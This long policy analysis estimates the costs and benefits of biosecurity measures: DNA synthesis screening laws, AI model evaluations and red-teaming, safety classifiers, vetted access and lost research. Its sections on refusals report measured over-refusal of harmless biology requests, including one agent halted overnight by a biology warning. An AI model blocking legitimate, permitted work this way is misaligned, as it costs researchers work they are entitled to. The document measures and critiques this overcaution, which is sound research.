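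The RAND team adapted their model from one developed at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The Centre published *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening for the UK*, by Fady, Nelson and colleagues, in December 2025. The study uses the usual method for appraising government policy to assess a legal duty to screen. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) reports that the study found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, from a lower chance of pandemics, toxin releases and other incidents. It also reports that the policy was good value under most reasonable assumptions, and describes the costs as modest and ongoing.

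The British policy's benefit-cost ratio of 3.5 leaves less room for error than the EU law's 6.2. If both studies overestimated the risk by a factor of four, the EU law's benefits would still exceed its costs, but the British policy's would not.

Part of the gap probably comes from the size of the two economies. A country that screens its own orders bears the whole cost, but a national study normally counts only the harm prevented to its own residents, even though a pandemic would harm people in other countries too. The UK economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's. In the RAND model, a 10% larger EU economy raises the benefits by 9.6%, and GDP is not among the ten inputs that most affect costs. Sellers in smaller markets also have fewer orders over which to spread their fixed costs.

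Size alone would make the British ratio about a fifth of the EU's, but the actual gap is less than twofold. Other inputs must therefore raise the British ratio relative to the EU's, such as the share of attacks that screening would stop or the expected loss of research.

### How independent the two results are

The two favourable studies come from different institutions, but they share a model and an author, the economist Richard Bruns (for the RAND study, see Zakaria, Franchi and colleagues, 2026). Bruns also co-wrote the $10–22 trillion estimate of America's COVID-19 losses. An error in the model's structure could easily affect both ratios, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than that of independent studies.

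The RAND study also received money from Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that wants more screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set out Sentinel Bio's goal of getting more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to screen both orders and customers by 2030. On its web page, RAND Europe describes the study as "commissioned by Sentinel Bio" and, further down, as "independently initiated". It says donors have no influence over findings.

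None of this shows that a particular number is wrong, and sceptics can request the team's spreadsheet to see how changing the probability affects the result. But the two ratios are closer to one piece of evidence than to two until someone outside this small group builds a different model.

### Would screening pay in the United States?

Hovde and colleagues expect the American ratio to be broadly similar to the British one, though they do not calculate it separately. They suggest that it might be better because American sellers are larger, the country has about 55% of the world market, and an American law would put pressure on other governments to follow. They wrote their paper for the American Enterprise Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The latter has endorsed a Senate bill to require screening, as Rocco reports in *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and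 Innovation Act*.

The RAND figures allow a rough estimate of the American cost. In the EU, sellers and researchers would together spend about 20% of the value of the market on compliance. Hovde and colleagues put the American market at $1.6 billion in 2024, so the same share would be $320 million a year. Adding the cost of lost research, in the same proportion as in the EU, brings the total to about $600 million. Hovde and colleagues also cite a projection that the market will reach $9.3 billion by 2034. The cost could then grow almost sixfold, unless better software reduces the need for human review. The estimate assumes that American rules would add as much screening as the EU law, which is doubtful if more American sellers already screen.

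The two groups disagree about how a legal duty to screen would affect costs. In the RAND model, a mandate makes screening more expensive because companies become more cautious. Nearly all the sellers and scientists Hovde and colleagues interviewed said that the biggest current cost is not knowing how much screening is enough. A law would remove that cost if its standards were clear, but add to it if they were vague.

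On October 13, 2026, a US federal standard for DNA synthesis screening was due to change from checking whether a sequence resembles one on a government list to checking what the sequence does. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported on October 2 that the government had still not issued the promised guidance. Without it, sellers may reject harmless orders or pay for unnecessary checks, and both costs belong in C.

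Some policymakers worry about regulatory capture, in which large companies support rules that mainly burden their smaller rivals. Hovde and colleagues think this is unlikely because free screening software is available and many small sellers make difficult, expensive products for which screening is a minor cost. Their argument applies best to the price of the software. The RAND study still predicts a heavier relative burden for smaller firms and research groups, because they must also learn the rules and keep records.

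Both published ratios come from research organisations, and the governments that would enforce the rules have been less specific. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked the British government for its assessment of the UK study. The minister replied that the science department had invited the think tank to present its analysis, but neither accepted nor disputed the ratio (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). RAND Europe asks the European Commission to include quantitative costs and benefits in its impact assessment for the Biotech Act. An official estimate of the cost to sellers would be especially useful, because the 90% interval for that cost runs from €30 million to €870 million.

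### How much screening already happens

The benefit of a new screening law depends on how much screening it adds to what companies already do. Hovde and colleagues cite an expert estimate that 20% of orders for synthetic DNA go unscreened. Since 2009, an industry group has claimed that its members, who all screen orders, have about 80% of the world market, but the RAND team found that nobody had verified this.

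A world map of DNA sellers lists about 1,000 companies in 81 countries. Researchers know that 69 of them screen and 16 do not, but they know little about the rest.

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a 2026 report that Monrad and colleagues also attribute to Sentinel Bio, estimates that about 80% of commercial sellers must screen before the risk falls meaningfully. How close the world is to that target depends on the measure. It may already be close by share of orders, but the known figure by number of companies is 7%. The share of companies is probably the better guide to the risk of attacks, because a buyer with bad intentions can choose a small seller as easily as a large one. The share of orders may be better for accidents, since people who order something dangerous by mistake are not looking for a seller that doesn't screen.

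Researchers also found gaps in existing screening in 2026. Less effective screening lowers r, which reduces the benefit proportionally while the cost stays about the same. If screening were half as effective as the RAND team assumes, the mandatory law would avoid €3.10 in losses per €1 of cost instead of €6.20. At a quarter of the assumed effectiveness, it would avoid about €1.60. With half the assumed effectiveness and a pandemic probability of 0.3%, the benefit-cost ratio falls to between 1.0 and 1.2. The RAND team also assumes that regulators will keep updating the rules as new problems appear, so slow updates alone would lower the ratio.

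In the model's sensitivity analysis, a 10% fall in the compliance rate reduces the benefits of screening by about 14%, because it leaves more non-compliant sellers for an attacker to find, but reduces the costs by only 9%.

Large sellers operate in many countries and might apply EU screening rules to all their customers. RAND Europe estimates that this would raise the EU's annual benefit from €4.1 billion to €6.1 billion, or €9.20 per €1 of cost, without adding much to EU costs. It considers this scenario plausible but warns that some companies might move instead. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects a similar effect from the United States, where access to the market could persuade foreign sellers to screen without a treaty.

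### Where the law stands in late 2026

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed mandatory screening as part of the EU Biotech Act. When the RAND study came out in March 2026, the Act's scope and enforcement were still under negotiation, so the study's estimates for the mandatory policy may not match the final law. A narrower law would cost less but might lose much of the benefit, because much of the effect on attacks depends on near-complete coverage.

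Senator Tom Cotton introduced the American proposal, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on 29 January 2026 with Senator Amy Klobuchar as co-sponsor. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require sellers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The bill's text calls screening a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader system. If Congress replaced screening after a few years, sellers would have less time to recover the cost of setting it up.

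In September 2026 the bill was still moving through the Senate, alongside a narrower House bill, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening. ChinaTalk notes that DNA sellers would bear most of the burden, so the safeguard would cost the AI companies little. It also puts China's share of the world's DNA sellers at about 34%, which limits what American and European laws can achieve without Chinese cooperation.

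A new federal policy already covers publicly funded science in the United States. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the system workable and asks Congress to extend it to everyone else. Hovde and colleagues argue, reasonably, that universal screening would add little cost for companies that already serve federally funded researchers. But the Senate bill wouldn't make those researchers' orders safer either, because the policy already covers them. The bill's costs and benefits both come from the remaining customers, including private companies, foreign buyers and anyone outside an institution. This group probably places a small share of orders and accounts for a larger share of the risk.

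The UK relies on guidance. *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), sets out what the government expects of sellers and buyers, and the February 2026 answer in Parliament described it as voluntary. DSIT said it was monitoring how many companies follow the guidance, and it has commissioned a survey of sellers (DSIT and RAND Europe's *Engineering Biology Responsible Innovation Implementation and Monitoring Survey*). Good data on compliance would help both models. In the EU model, voluntary guidance stops only 1% of attacks. If British sellers follow theirs closely, that figure is too low and mandatory screening would add less than either study assumes.

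## Measured costs of evaluating and restricting AI models

RAND Europe roughly estimated each cost of synthesis screening, but no estimate as complete seems to exist for evaluating and restricting AI models. Developers have published the computing cost of their filters, and outside researchers have counted refusals on test questions. Most other costs have to be estimated from budgets and hours worked. As with screening, C includes only the costs that a measure adds to existing practice.

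### Evaluations

Developers pay to test their own models, taxpayers fund public testing institutes, and charities fund many of the laboratory trials. The cheapest tests are sets of questions or tasks that a computer can run and mark. For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), 14 specialists wrote 107 biology tasks, and 16 combinations of model and software ran each task three times, for 5,136 runs. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) paid about $40,000 for the 21,730 runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which covered other subjects, or $1.84 each. At that price the biology runs would cost about $9,500. Writing the tasks costs more. If each task took a specialist 20 hours at $100 an hour (both figures are assumptions), the set cost $214,000.

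In expert red-teaming, people try to make a model give answers its developer wants it to withhold. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack one of Anthropic's systems and offered up to $15,000 for a success. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). At an assumed $100 an hour, that time is worth about $470,000, though Anthropic will have paid less because most participants earned no large bounty.

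Laboratory trials cost more per answer. If each of the 153 novices in Active Site's eight-week trial worked 20 hours a week and an hour was worth $25, their time alone would have cost $612,000. Laboratory space, materials and supervision could easily double or triple the total.

A developer that paid for all three would probably spend only a few million dollars. Public institutes have larger budgets. Britain's AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year, and its American counterpart had up to $10 million in the 2024 fiscal year. These institutes also study cyberattacks and other dangers, so counting the whole British budget as spending on biology would overstate C.

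Delaying a model's release could cost far more than testing it. If a new model is worth $100 million a week to its users and developer, a two-week delay for evaluation would cost them $200 million, more than 400 times the red-teaming estimate. Developers can avoid most of this cost by testing while they finish other work, so the relevant figure is the delay that testing adds, which they rarely publish.

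### Laws that require testing

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the EU AI Act contains the best-known official estimate of the cost of complying with an AI law. For a high-risk system worth €170,000, it estimated €6,000–7,000 for compliance and another €3,000–7,500 for verification, which together equal 5–9% of the system's value. These figures describe products such as recruitment software. Legislators later added duties for general-purpose models, including evaluations of the most powerful ones, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of testing a frontier model for biological risk.

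California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one fine is at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. This gives a sense of scale, but complying could cost more or less than the fine.

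Most large developers already test for biological risk and publish safety documents, so these laws may add little cost beyond legal review and reporting. An outside audit would add more. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* recommends that government-licensed private auditors audit frontier models. The cost of an audit that only repeated the developer's own tests might be similar to the sums above, but if the audit had to finish before release, the delay would matter more than the auditor's fee.

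### Filters on model answers

The best-measured cost of restricting AI models is the extra computing needed to run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check questions and answers and block those that look dangerous. Many developers now use classifiers, and they can pass this cost on in their prices.

Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers raised the computing needed to answer users by 23.7%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about one more in every 263 requests. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of attempts to bypass its safeguards with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. Sharma and colleagues considered the increases in computing and refusals compatible with deployment. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) acknowledged that these increases had limited the system's viability.

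The newer system uses much less computing. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, an intermediate version stopped more attacks but required 50% more computing. The company then added a check that uses very little computing to screen all traffic, and kept the more demanding classifier for suspicious exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that this reduced the extra computing by a factor of 40, which is consistent with the final figure of roughly 1%. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

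A developer that spends $5 billion a year answering users (an invented figure) would pay $1.2 billion a year for the first system and about $50 million for the newer one. An estimate of C from early 2025 could therefore be more than twenty times too high by 2026. The 1% may be slightly low, because Anthropic calculated it for Claude Opus 4.0, a larger model, and a filter of a given size adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a larger model. The company's published percentages also exclude the cost of the staff who build and update the filters.

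The refusal rates are averages over all users, most of whom never ask about biology, so they can understate how often biologists are wrongly refused. If biologists sent 1% of harmless requests and received every wrongful refusal, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the system refuses 5% of their harmless requests, and the earlier rate of 0.38% would mean 38%. Sharma and colleagues' results also suggest that wrongful refusals are more common for scientific questions, since their classifiers wrongly flagged about 26% of a set of hard chemistry questions.

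### Biologists whose work models refuse

Researchers outside the large developers began measuring model refusals directly in 2026. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used 47 sets of three protein-design requests and put each request to 19 models five times. The requests in each set describe the same task with different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. *BioFirewall* (2026) instead asked models to judge whether harmless and toxin sequences were hazardous, and counted how often they refused to engage at all.

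| Model | Test | Harmless requests refused | Highest-risk requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Weidener and colleagues | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Weidener and colleagues | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | Weidener and colleagues | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Weidener and colleagues | 33.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Weidener and colleagues | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | Weidener and colleagues | 3.0% | 81.7% |
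| Claude Sonnet 5 | *BioFirewall* | 37.6% | 82.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | *BioFirewall* | 6.6% | 76.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | *BioFirewall* | 0% | 0% |

Thirteen of the 19 models in the first test refused 6% or less of the harmless requests, so heavy refusal is a choice some developers make. Heavier refusal doesn't always reduce risk. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals of harmless requests more than doubled, but refusals at the highest tier were already at 100%, so on this test at least, C rose and r did not. The two newer Claude models in *BioFirewall* differ almost sixfold in how often they refuse harmless requests, but chance could explain the difference in their refusal rates for toxins.

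However, a model with a low refusal rate may answer requests it should refuse. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any careful model should refuse, and three models refused about 1% of them.

Refusals also depend on the task. Weidener and colleagues found that Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict the structure of a harmless protein, 84% of requests to design an enzyme and 100% of requests to make a protein more stable. The models gave the same policy reason for nearly all of these refusals, which suggests that a general filter was responsible. Wintermute and colleagues likewise found that OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of their routine tasks before GPT-5.5 could reason about them, while the model itself declined only another 4%.

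Wintermute and colleagues adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and wrote another 46 that concealed a hazard in the attached data. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards, and nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often. They suspect that the filters react to alarming words, which are common in ordinary virology. If so, the filters obstruct legitimate users and prevent little of the misuse they are meant to stop. But the hazardous tasks were written to avoid alarming words, which makes them an especially hard test for such a filter. It might catch a less careful attacker more often.

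These percentages don't measure how often AI models refuse a working biologist's requests. The test requests cluster near the subjects that worry developers, whereas a biologist also asks for help with statistics, code and grant forms. Employees of companies that develop or use AI for biology wrote the two larger tests, and they would benefit from fewer refusals. Any count of wrongful refusals also depends on a judgment about which refusals are wrongful. Wintermute and colleagues say that a cautious developer might reasonably refuse some of their routine tasks, and the highest tier in the test by Weidener and colleagues includes work that could lead to an antitoxin.

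Published refusal rates may understate the harm to long automated tasks, because one refusal can end the task. If each of ten steps had an independent 5% chance of refusal, the task would fail 40% of the time. Refusals within one task are probably related, so the actual failure rate would be lower, but still well above 5%.

### A deliberately broad filter

Anthropic accepted a very high rate of wrongful refusals when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. At launch, it blocked almost all biology queries to the model and passed them to Opus 5, an older and less capable model, in what Anthropic calls a fallback (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The launch drew an immediate backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

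An August update cut biology fallbacks, in which Fable 5 passes a question to Opus 5, by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mostly by letting Fable 5 answer questions about health and education. It still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so Anthropic described it as not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. The 85% figure is therefore a poor measure of the loss to professional researchers, who may have seen hardly any improvement.

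According to Anthropic, the broad filter also let it release the model to everyone weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a more precise one. At the invented figure of $100 million a week used earlier, a six-week delay would have cost $600 million. Whether the company chose well depends on how much biologists lost by using Opus 5 in the meantime. With Opus 5 as a fallback, they lost only the difference between the two models, which is less than they would have lost by getting no answer.

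Some refusals of qualified scientists are also correct. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes virologists with civilian and military ties who tried to hide the purpose of their work from Anthropic. A request that looks legitimate can be part of a dangerous project, so a scientist's job title does not prove that a refusal was wrong.

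### Vetted access

Developers hope to reduce these losses by checking who users are and relaxing the filter for those they trust. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* page acknowledges that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. That programme is for selected institutions with service agreements. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes another tier, which provides access to its mainline models for organisations that supply extra information about themselves and their plans.

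OpenAI's specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, has narrower access. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported in April that the company was offering it to selected enterprise customers with strong security and governance. OpenAI's *Request access* page warns that the company may be unable to admit an applicant for now. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that the company pays for access by vetted developers working on biodefence.

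Anthropic's scheme is at an earlier stage for its strongest models. In late August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered free or discounted subscriptions to 10,000 scientists in all fields, but limited those in biology and chemistry to Opus-class models. The company had just enrolled the first participants in a separate programme, developed with the US government, that gives life scientists access to its more powerful Mythos-class models. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the company expected to open enrolment soon.

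Vetting requires applicants to complete paperwork and wait, and people outside approved institutions may not qualify. A user's complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, describes leaving an AI agent to work overnight before a deadline and finding that a biology warning had stopped it. The user had reported a similar problem a year earlier. One complaint can't show how common this is, but it illustrates how a single block can waste a night's work, a loss that an average refusal rate doesn't measure.

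Exempting vetted users can also weaken the safeguard. In Righetti's risk model, people with laboratory doctorates account for about three quarters of today's risk from lone attackers. Good vetting would admit very few dangerous people from that group, but an analyst who lowers C to account for exemptions should also lower r a little.

### A worked example

The value of time lost to wrongful refusals is:

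**users × requests a year × wrongful-refusal rate × hours lost per refusal × value of an hour**

Only some of these quantities have any evidence behind them.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists using the model | 10,000 | Assumption, borrowed from the size of Anthropic's offer to all scientists |
| Requests per person per working day | 10 | Assumption |
| Working days a year | 220 | Assumption |
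| Time lost per wrongful refusal | 15 minutes | Assumption |
| Value of an hour | $75 | Assumption |

Together the users make 22 million requests a year. The three refusal rates below are published, but applying any of them to all the requests a biologist makes in a working day is another assumption.

| Wrongful-refusal rate | Refusals a year | Hours lost | Hours per person | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
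| 0.05% (Anthropic, all traffic) | 11,000 | 2,750 | 0.3 | $0.2 million |
| 6.6% (Opus 4.8 in *BioFirewall*) | 1.45 million | 363,000 | 36 | $27 million |
| 37.6% (Sonnet 5 in *BioFirewall*) | 8.27 million | 2.07 million | 207 | $155 million |

The last row can't be right. If the model saves each biologist two hours a week, or 88 hours a year, it is worth $66 million to all of them combined. Few would keep losing 207 hours to save 88. They would switch to a model that refuses less, or stop using AI for that work, so they could lose at most that $66 million. Switching probably keeps the loss well below that, since many models refuse little. It may also reduce r, because an attacker can switch too.

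The middle row is the most useful, though its $27 million estimate depends heavily on the number of users. With the other inputs unchanged, the cost would be about $410 million a year for all 150,000 people with laboratory doctorates in Righetti's model, and $2.7 billion for a million users. Each figure drops by two thirds if the system falls back to a weaker model and the user loses five minutes instead of fifteen.

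Vetted access could recover much of the loss. If a developer exempted 80% of the 10,000 biologists from the filter, and each successful applicant spent ten hours applying, the applications would cost $6 million once and the exemptions would save about $22 million a year. The remaining 2,000 biologists would still lose a total of $5.4 million a year. Exempting only 20% would save $5.4 million a year, and if the other 80% had also spent ten hours each applying, the scheme would cost more than it saved in its first year.

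The estimate covers only time, not the results lost when a biologist abandons an experiment because the model won't help. Those results may be worth far more than fifteen minutes.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also remove hazardous biology from a model's training text, which leaves the model with less hazardous knowledge to reveal and may mean its answers need fewer filters. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by training language models of 6.9 billion parameters with and without such material. It found that filtering the data added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and it found no loss of unrelated abilities. For an illustrative training run costing $100 million, the extra computing would cost less than $1 million.

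That result is encouraging, but it covers only unrelated abilities. The people who lose most are those whose legitimate work needs the missing material, such as virologists, and a test of general knowledge barely measures their loss. Models much larger than 6.9 billion parameters might also behave differently.

The loss of ability from excluding training data is clearer in biological models because they train on the genetic sequences themselves. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data for Evo 2, its 2025 genome model. The model then performed poorly on proteins from human viruses, as its developers intended. This also makes it less useful for designing vaccines against those viruses, but may not affect research on inherited disease.

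Restricting access to the data could spare some legitimate users if access is tiered. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* quotes Steph Guerra of RAND, who wants tiers that let legitimate scientists still reach the datasets with the most potential for misuse. Axios reports that more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on such data. Under tiered access, the burden would be administrative work rather than lost ability, and much of that work would fall on academic groups that now share their data freely. The rules would change less for companies, which already keep much of their biological data private.

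### Withholding weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run or modify the model without the developer's filters. Keeping the weights private makes other safeguards easier to enforce, but users lose a cheap model they can adapt and run on their own computers.

Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) estimates that users could have saved about $25 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones that performed as well and cost less. Users did not make these savings, so the estimate doesn't measure what they would lose if open models disappeared. It also leaves out the benefits of open models for privacy, academic research on the models themselves, and competition that holds down the price of closed models.

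C should include only the losses that a biological rule causes, so even a perfect estimate of the value of open models would be the wrong number. Developers also withhold weights for commercial reasons, and the rule adds no cost when they would have withheld them anyway. When the rule changes the decision, the cost is the difference in value between the withheld model and the best substitute that users can still get. If the developer can publish a version without hazardous biology, that difference may be confined to a small part of biology.

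Suppose that a group of open models is worth $25 billion a year and that 2% of the value comes from biological work. A rule that removed half of that work would cost $250 million a year. If the developers withheld the models and users had no good substitute, the cost would approach $25 billion a year, a hundred times as much. The narrow rule is cheaper only if developers can separate dangerous biology from everything else, which *Deep Ignorance* set out to test.

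Sceptics doubt that withholding weights would stop much. Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk*, written when leading open models matched GPT-3.5, points to a useful biological model that would cost about $1,000 in rented computing to train. It argues that software and data spread too easily for model regulation to work, and that governments should control DNA synthesis, equipment and automated laboratories instead. Its doubts about how much chatbots can help an attacker look weak now that Anthropic says Fable 5 could give significant uplift, but its point about substitutes is stronger. If an attacker can get an almost equally capable model elsewhere, withholding one set of weights has a full cost and a very small r.

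### Are these costs trivial?

People who favour restrictions can point out that filters add about 1% to computing costs, red-teaming costs less than a million dollars, and the worked example gives $27 million a year for 10,000 biologists. In his scenario without safeguards, Righetti valued the deaths that AI would add at about $105 billion a year. A filter that prevented 1% of that damage would be worth about $1 billion a year, more than the $410 million estimate for 150,000 biologists.

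But if there is only a 10% chance that AI has passed both of Righetti's tests, the same filter is worth $105 million a year. That is still much more than the loss to 10,000 biologists, but less than the loss to 150,000. Whether the cost is trivial therefore depends on how many people the filter obstructs and how much harm it prevents, and neither can be estimated from the size of a pandemic alone.

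Critics of restrictions say that companies count the burden on themselves and overlook the burden on users. The published figures partly support this, since Anthropic has reported its computing overhead to a tenth of a percentage point but has given only an average refusal rate across all traffic. An anonymous biologist goes further in a June 2026 essay, condensed in Summarised Essays' *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (2026), arguing that all technology has good and bad uses, so Anthropic should have to prove that AI biology is unusually dangerous before restricting it.

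The critics' argument puts too much weight on the burden of proof. Waiting for proof also carries expected losses, and a developer can't run the experiment that would settle the matter. But the critics are right that losses to users belong in C, and these losses are probably the largest part of C for a filter that now costs so little to run.

A developer could measure those losses cheaply by taking a random sample of 1,000 blocked biology requests, with users' consent, and asking independent biologists which ones the developer should have answered. If each request took ten minutes to review and the biologists charged $75 an hour, the review would cost $12,500.

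## Evidence on the cost of lost and delayed research

The discoveries that restrictions delay or prevent may be the largest part of C, and they are the hardest to value. Tuberculosis kills about 1.2 million people a year. If a vaccine would prevent half of those deaths, a rule that delayed it by one week would lead to about 12,000 more deaths. Nobody could identify those people or prove that the rule had delayed the vaccine. RAND Europe faced the same difficulty when it estimated the research lost to synthesis screening.

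### The American pathogen controls after 2001

The closest thing to an experiment on these costs is the change in US laboratory rules after the anthrax letters. The United States already kept a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could threaten public health. According to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 restricted who could have access to them, and a second law in 2002 tightened oversight further. Discover's *Study* reports that laboratories also had to document how they transported, guarded and used the agents.

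In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (2010), Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the laws, and compared the counts with US research funding. They did the same for Klebsiella, a group of common bacteria not restricted by the laws, as a control. The costs per paper can be calculated from the results in Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*.

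| | Papers per $1 million, before | Papers per $1 million, after | Cost per paper, before | Cost per paper, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |
| Klebsiella | No change | No change | No change | No change |

The laws didn't drive scientists out of the field. More papers appeared each year after 2002, more researchers joined, and more organisations worked together. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) summarises the finding by saying that research became more costly but was not stifled. The study team's university also reported new restrictions on international collaboration (CMU Portugal).

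Regulation may not explain all of the almost sixfold rise in the cost per anthrax paper, because the government also increased funding for research on possible bioweapons, and extra money usually buys fewer papers per dollar. If, for example, anthrax funding rose from $1 million to $10 million and the number of papers rose from 17 to 30, output per million dollars would fall from 17 to 3 even if the new rules cost nothing. The comparison with Klebsiella can't separate the effects of regulation and funding, because Klebsiella research presumably had no comparable increase in funding, so it rules out little beyond a general rise in the cost of publishing.

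Papers are also an imperfect measure of output, because some of the new money probably went to secure laboratories, which take years to build, and to vaccine development, which produces few papers. Two pathogens are a small sample too.

The figures are most useful as an upper limit on the loss. If the laws caused the entire decline, the same post-2002 research would have cost 82% less for anthrax and 57% less for Ebola under the old rules. On an assumed budget of $500 million a year, that is a loss of $290 million to $410 million a year. The true loss is probably well below this, but estimating it would require separating the effect of the rules from the effect of the funding.

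### Pauses and bans on risky experiments

Gain-of-function research changes a pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous, usually to learn how it might start a pandemic. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some of this work on influenza, SARS and MERS, and it lifted the pause in December 2017. The pause initially stopped about 20 projects, but officials later exempted roughly half.

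There seems to be no published estimate of what the pause cost. If it stopped ten projects for three years, and each was worth $500,000 a year, it delayed $15 million of research. The indirect cost could be larger, because some of the stopped projects were meant to develop animals in which other scientists could test MERS drugs and vaccines.

A broader restriction began in May 2025 with an executive order. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that officials had 120 days to put a new policy in place and that researchers who broke it could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, acted before the policy was in place. In a notice of 18 June, NIH (2025) gave grant holders until the end of the month to review their projects for dangerous work, and ruled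 out exceptions for anything it stopped.

NIH suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them and reported that NIH had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension in a letter to the White House. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute had tried to shorten the list by removing projects they judged safe. NIH's leadership overruled them and submitted every project for a temporary pause, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. Pausing every project avoided the risk that staff would wrongly clear a dangerous one, but it was certain to stop some harmless research.

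If each award is worth $500,000 a year, suspending 40 of them for a year delays $20 million of research, and suspending all 212 delays $106 million. The harm to health is much harder to estimate. If the suspensions had a 1% chance of delaying the tuberculosis vaccine by a week, the expected loss would be about 115 lives, but the 1% is invented and no one has evidence for a better figure.

The government published its policy in July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and no longer relies mainly on a list of named pathogens. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that institutions must assess all their life-science projects, including those nobody had thought risky, and train their researchers every year. If 300,000 researchers each spent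 two hours a year on this at $75 an hour, it would cost $45 million a year. Agencies have up to 120 days to issue guidance, so institutions may spend the autumn preparing without it.

### A year without science

These cases show how much money and paperwork restrictions required, but not what the lost research was worth. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimates the value of science as a whole. He compares a world where science continues as usual with one where it stops for a year. The value of a year of science is the difference in total welfare between the two worlds, counting everyone alive now and in the future.

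The benefits come through income and health.

- **Income.** Clancy assumes that new technology raises incomes by 1% a year. About 30% of the value of new technology draws directly on science, and he assumes a pause would halve that part for a year. Another 50% draws on science indirectly and would lose a fifth. Technological progress would therefore fall by a quarter, leaving incomes 0.25% lower in every later year.
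- **Health.** Global life expectancy has been rising by about 0.34 years each year. He attributes 56% of the rise to science, so a year of science adds about 0.19 years, or 0.26%, to the average life.

Clancy assumes that a discovery takes 74 years to benefit the average person worldwide, with 20 years to become a technology in rich countries and 54 more to spread. He also discounts the future by 2% a year to account for the chance that something like transformative AI makes past trends useless as a guide.

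The model treats biological risk as a "time of perils" that starts around 2038 in the main version. From then on, advanced biotechnology raises everyone's annual chance of death by an amount d. A one-year pause delays the start by a year, so the world spends one year less in danger.

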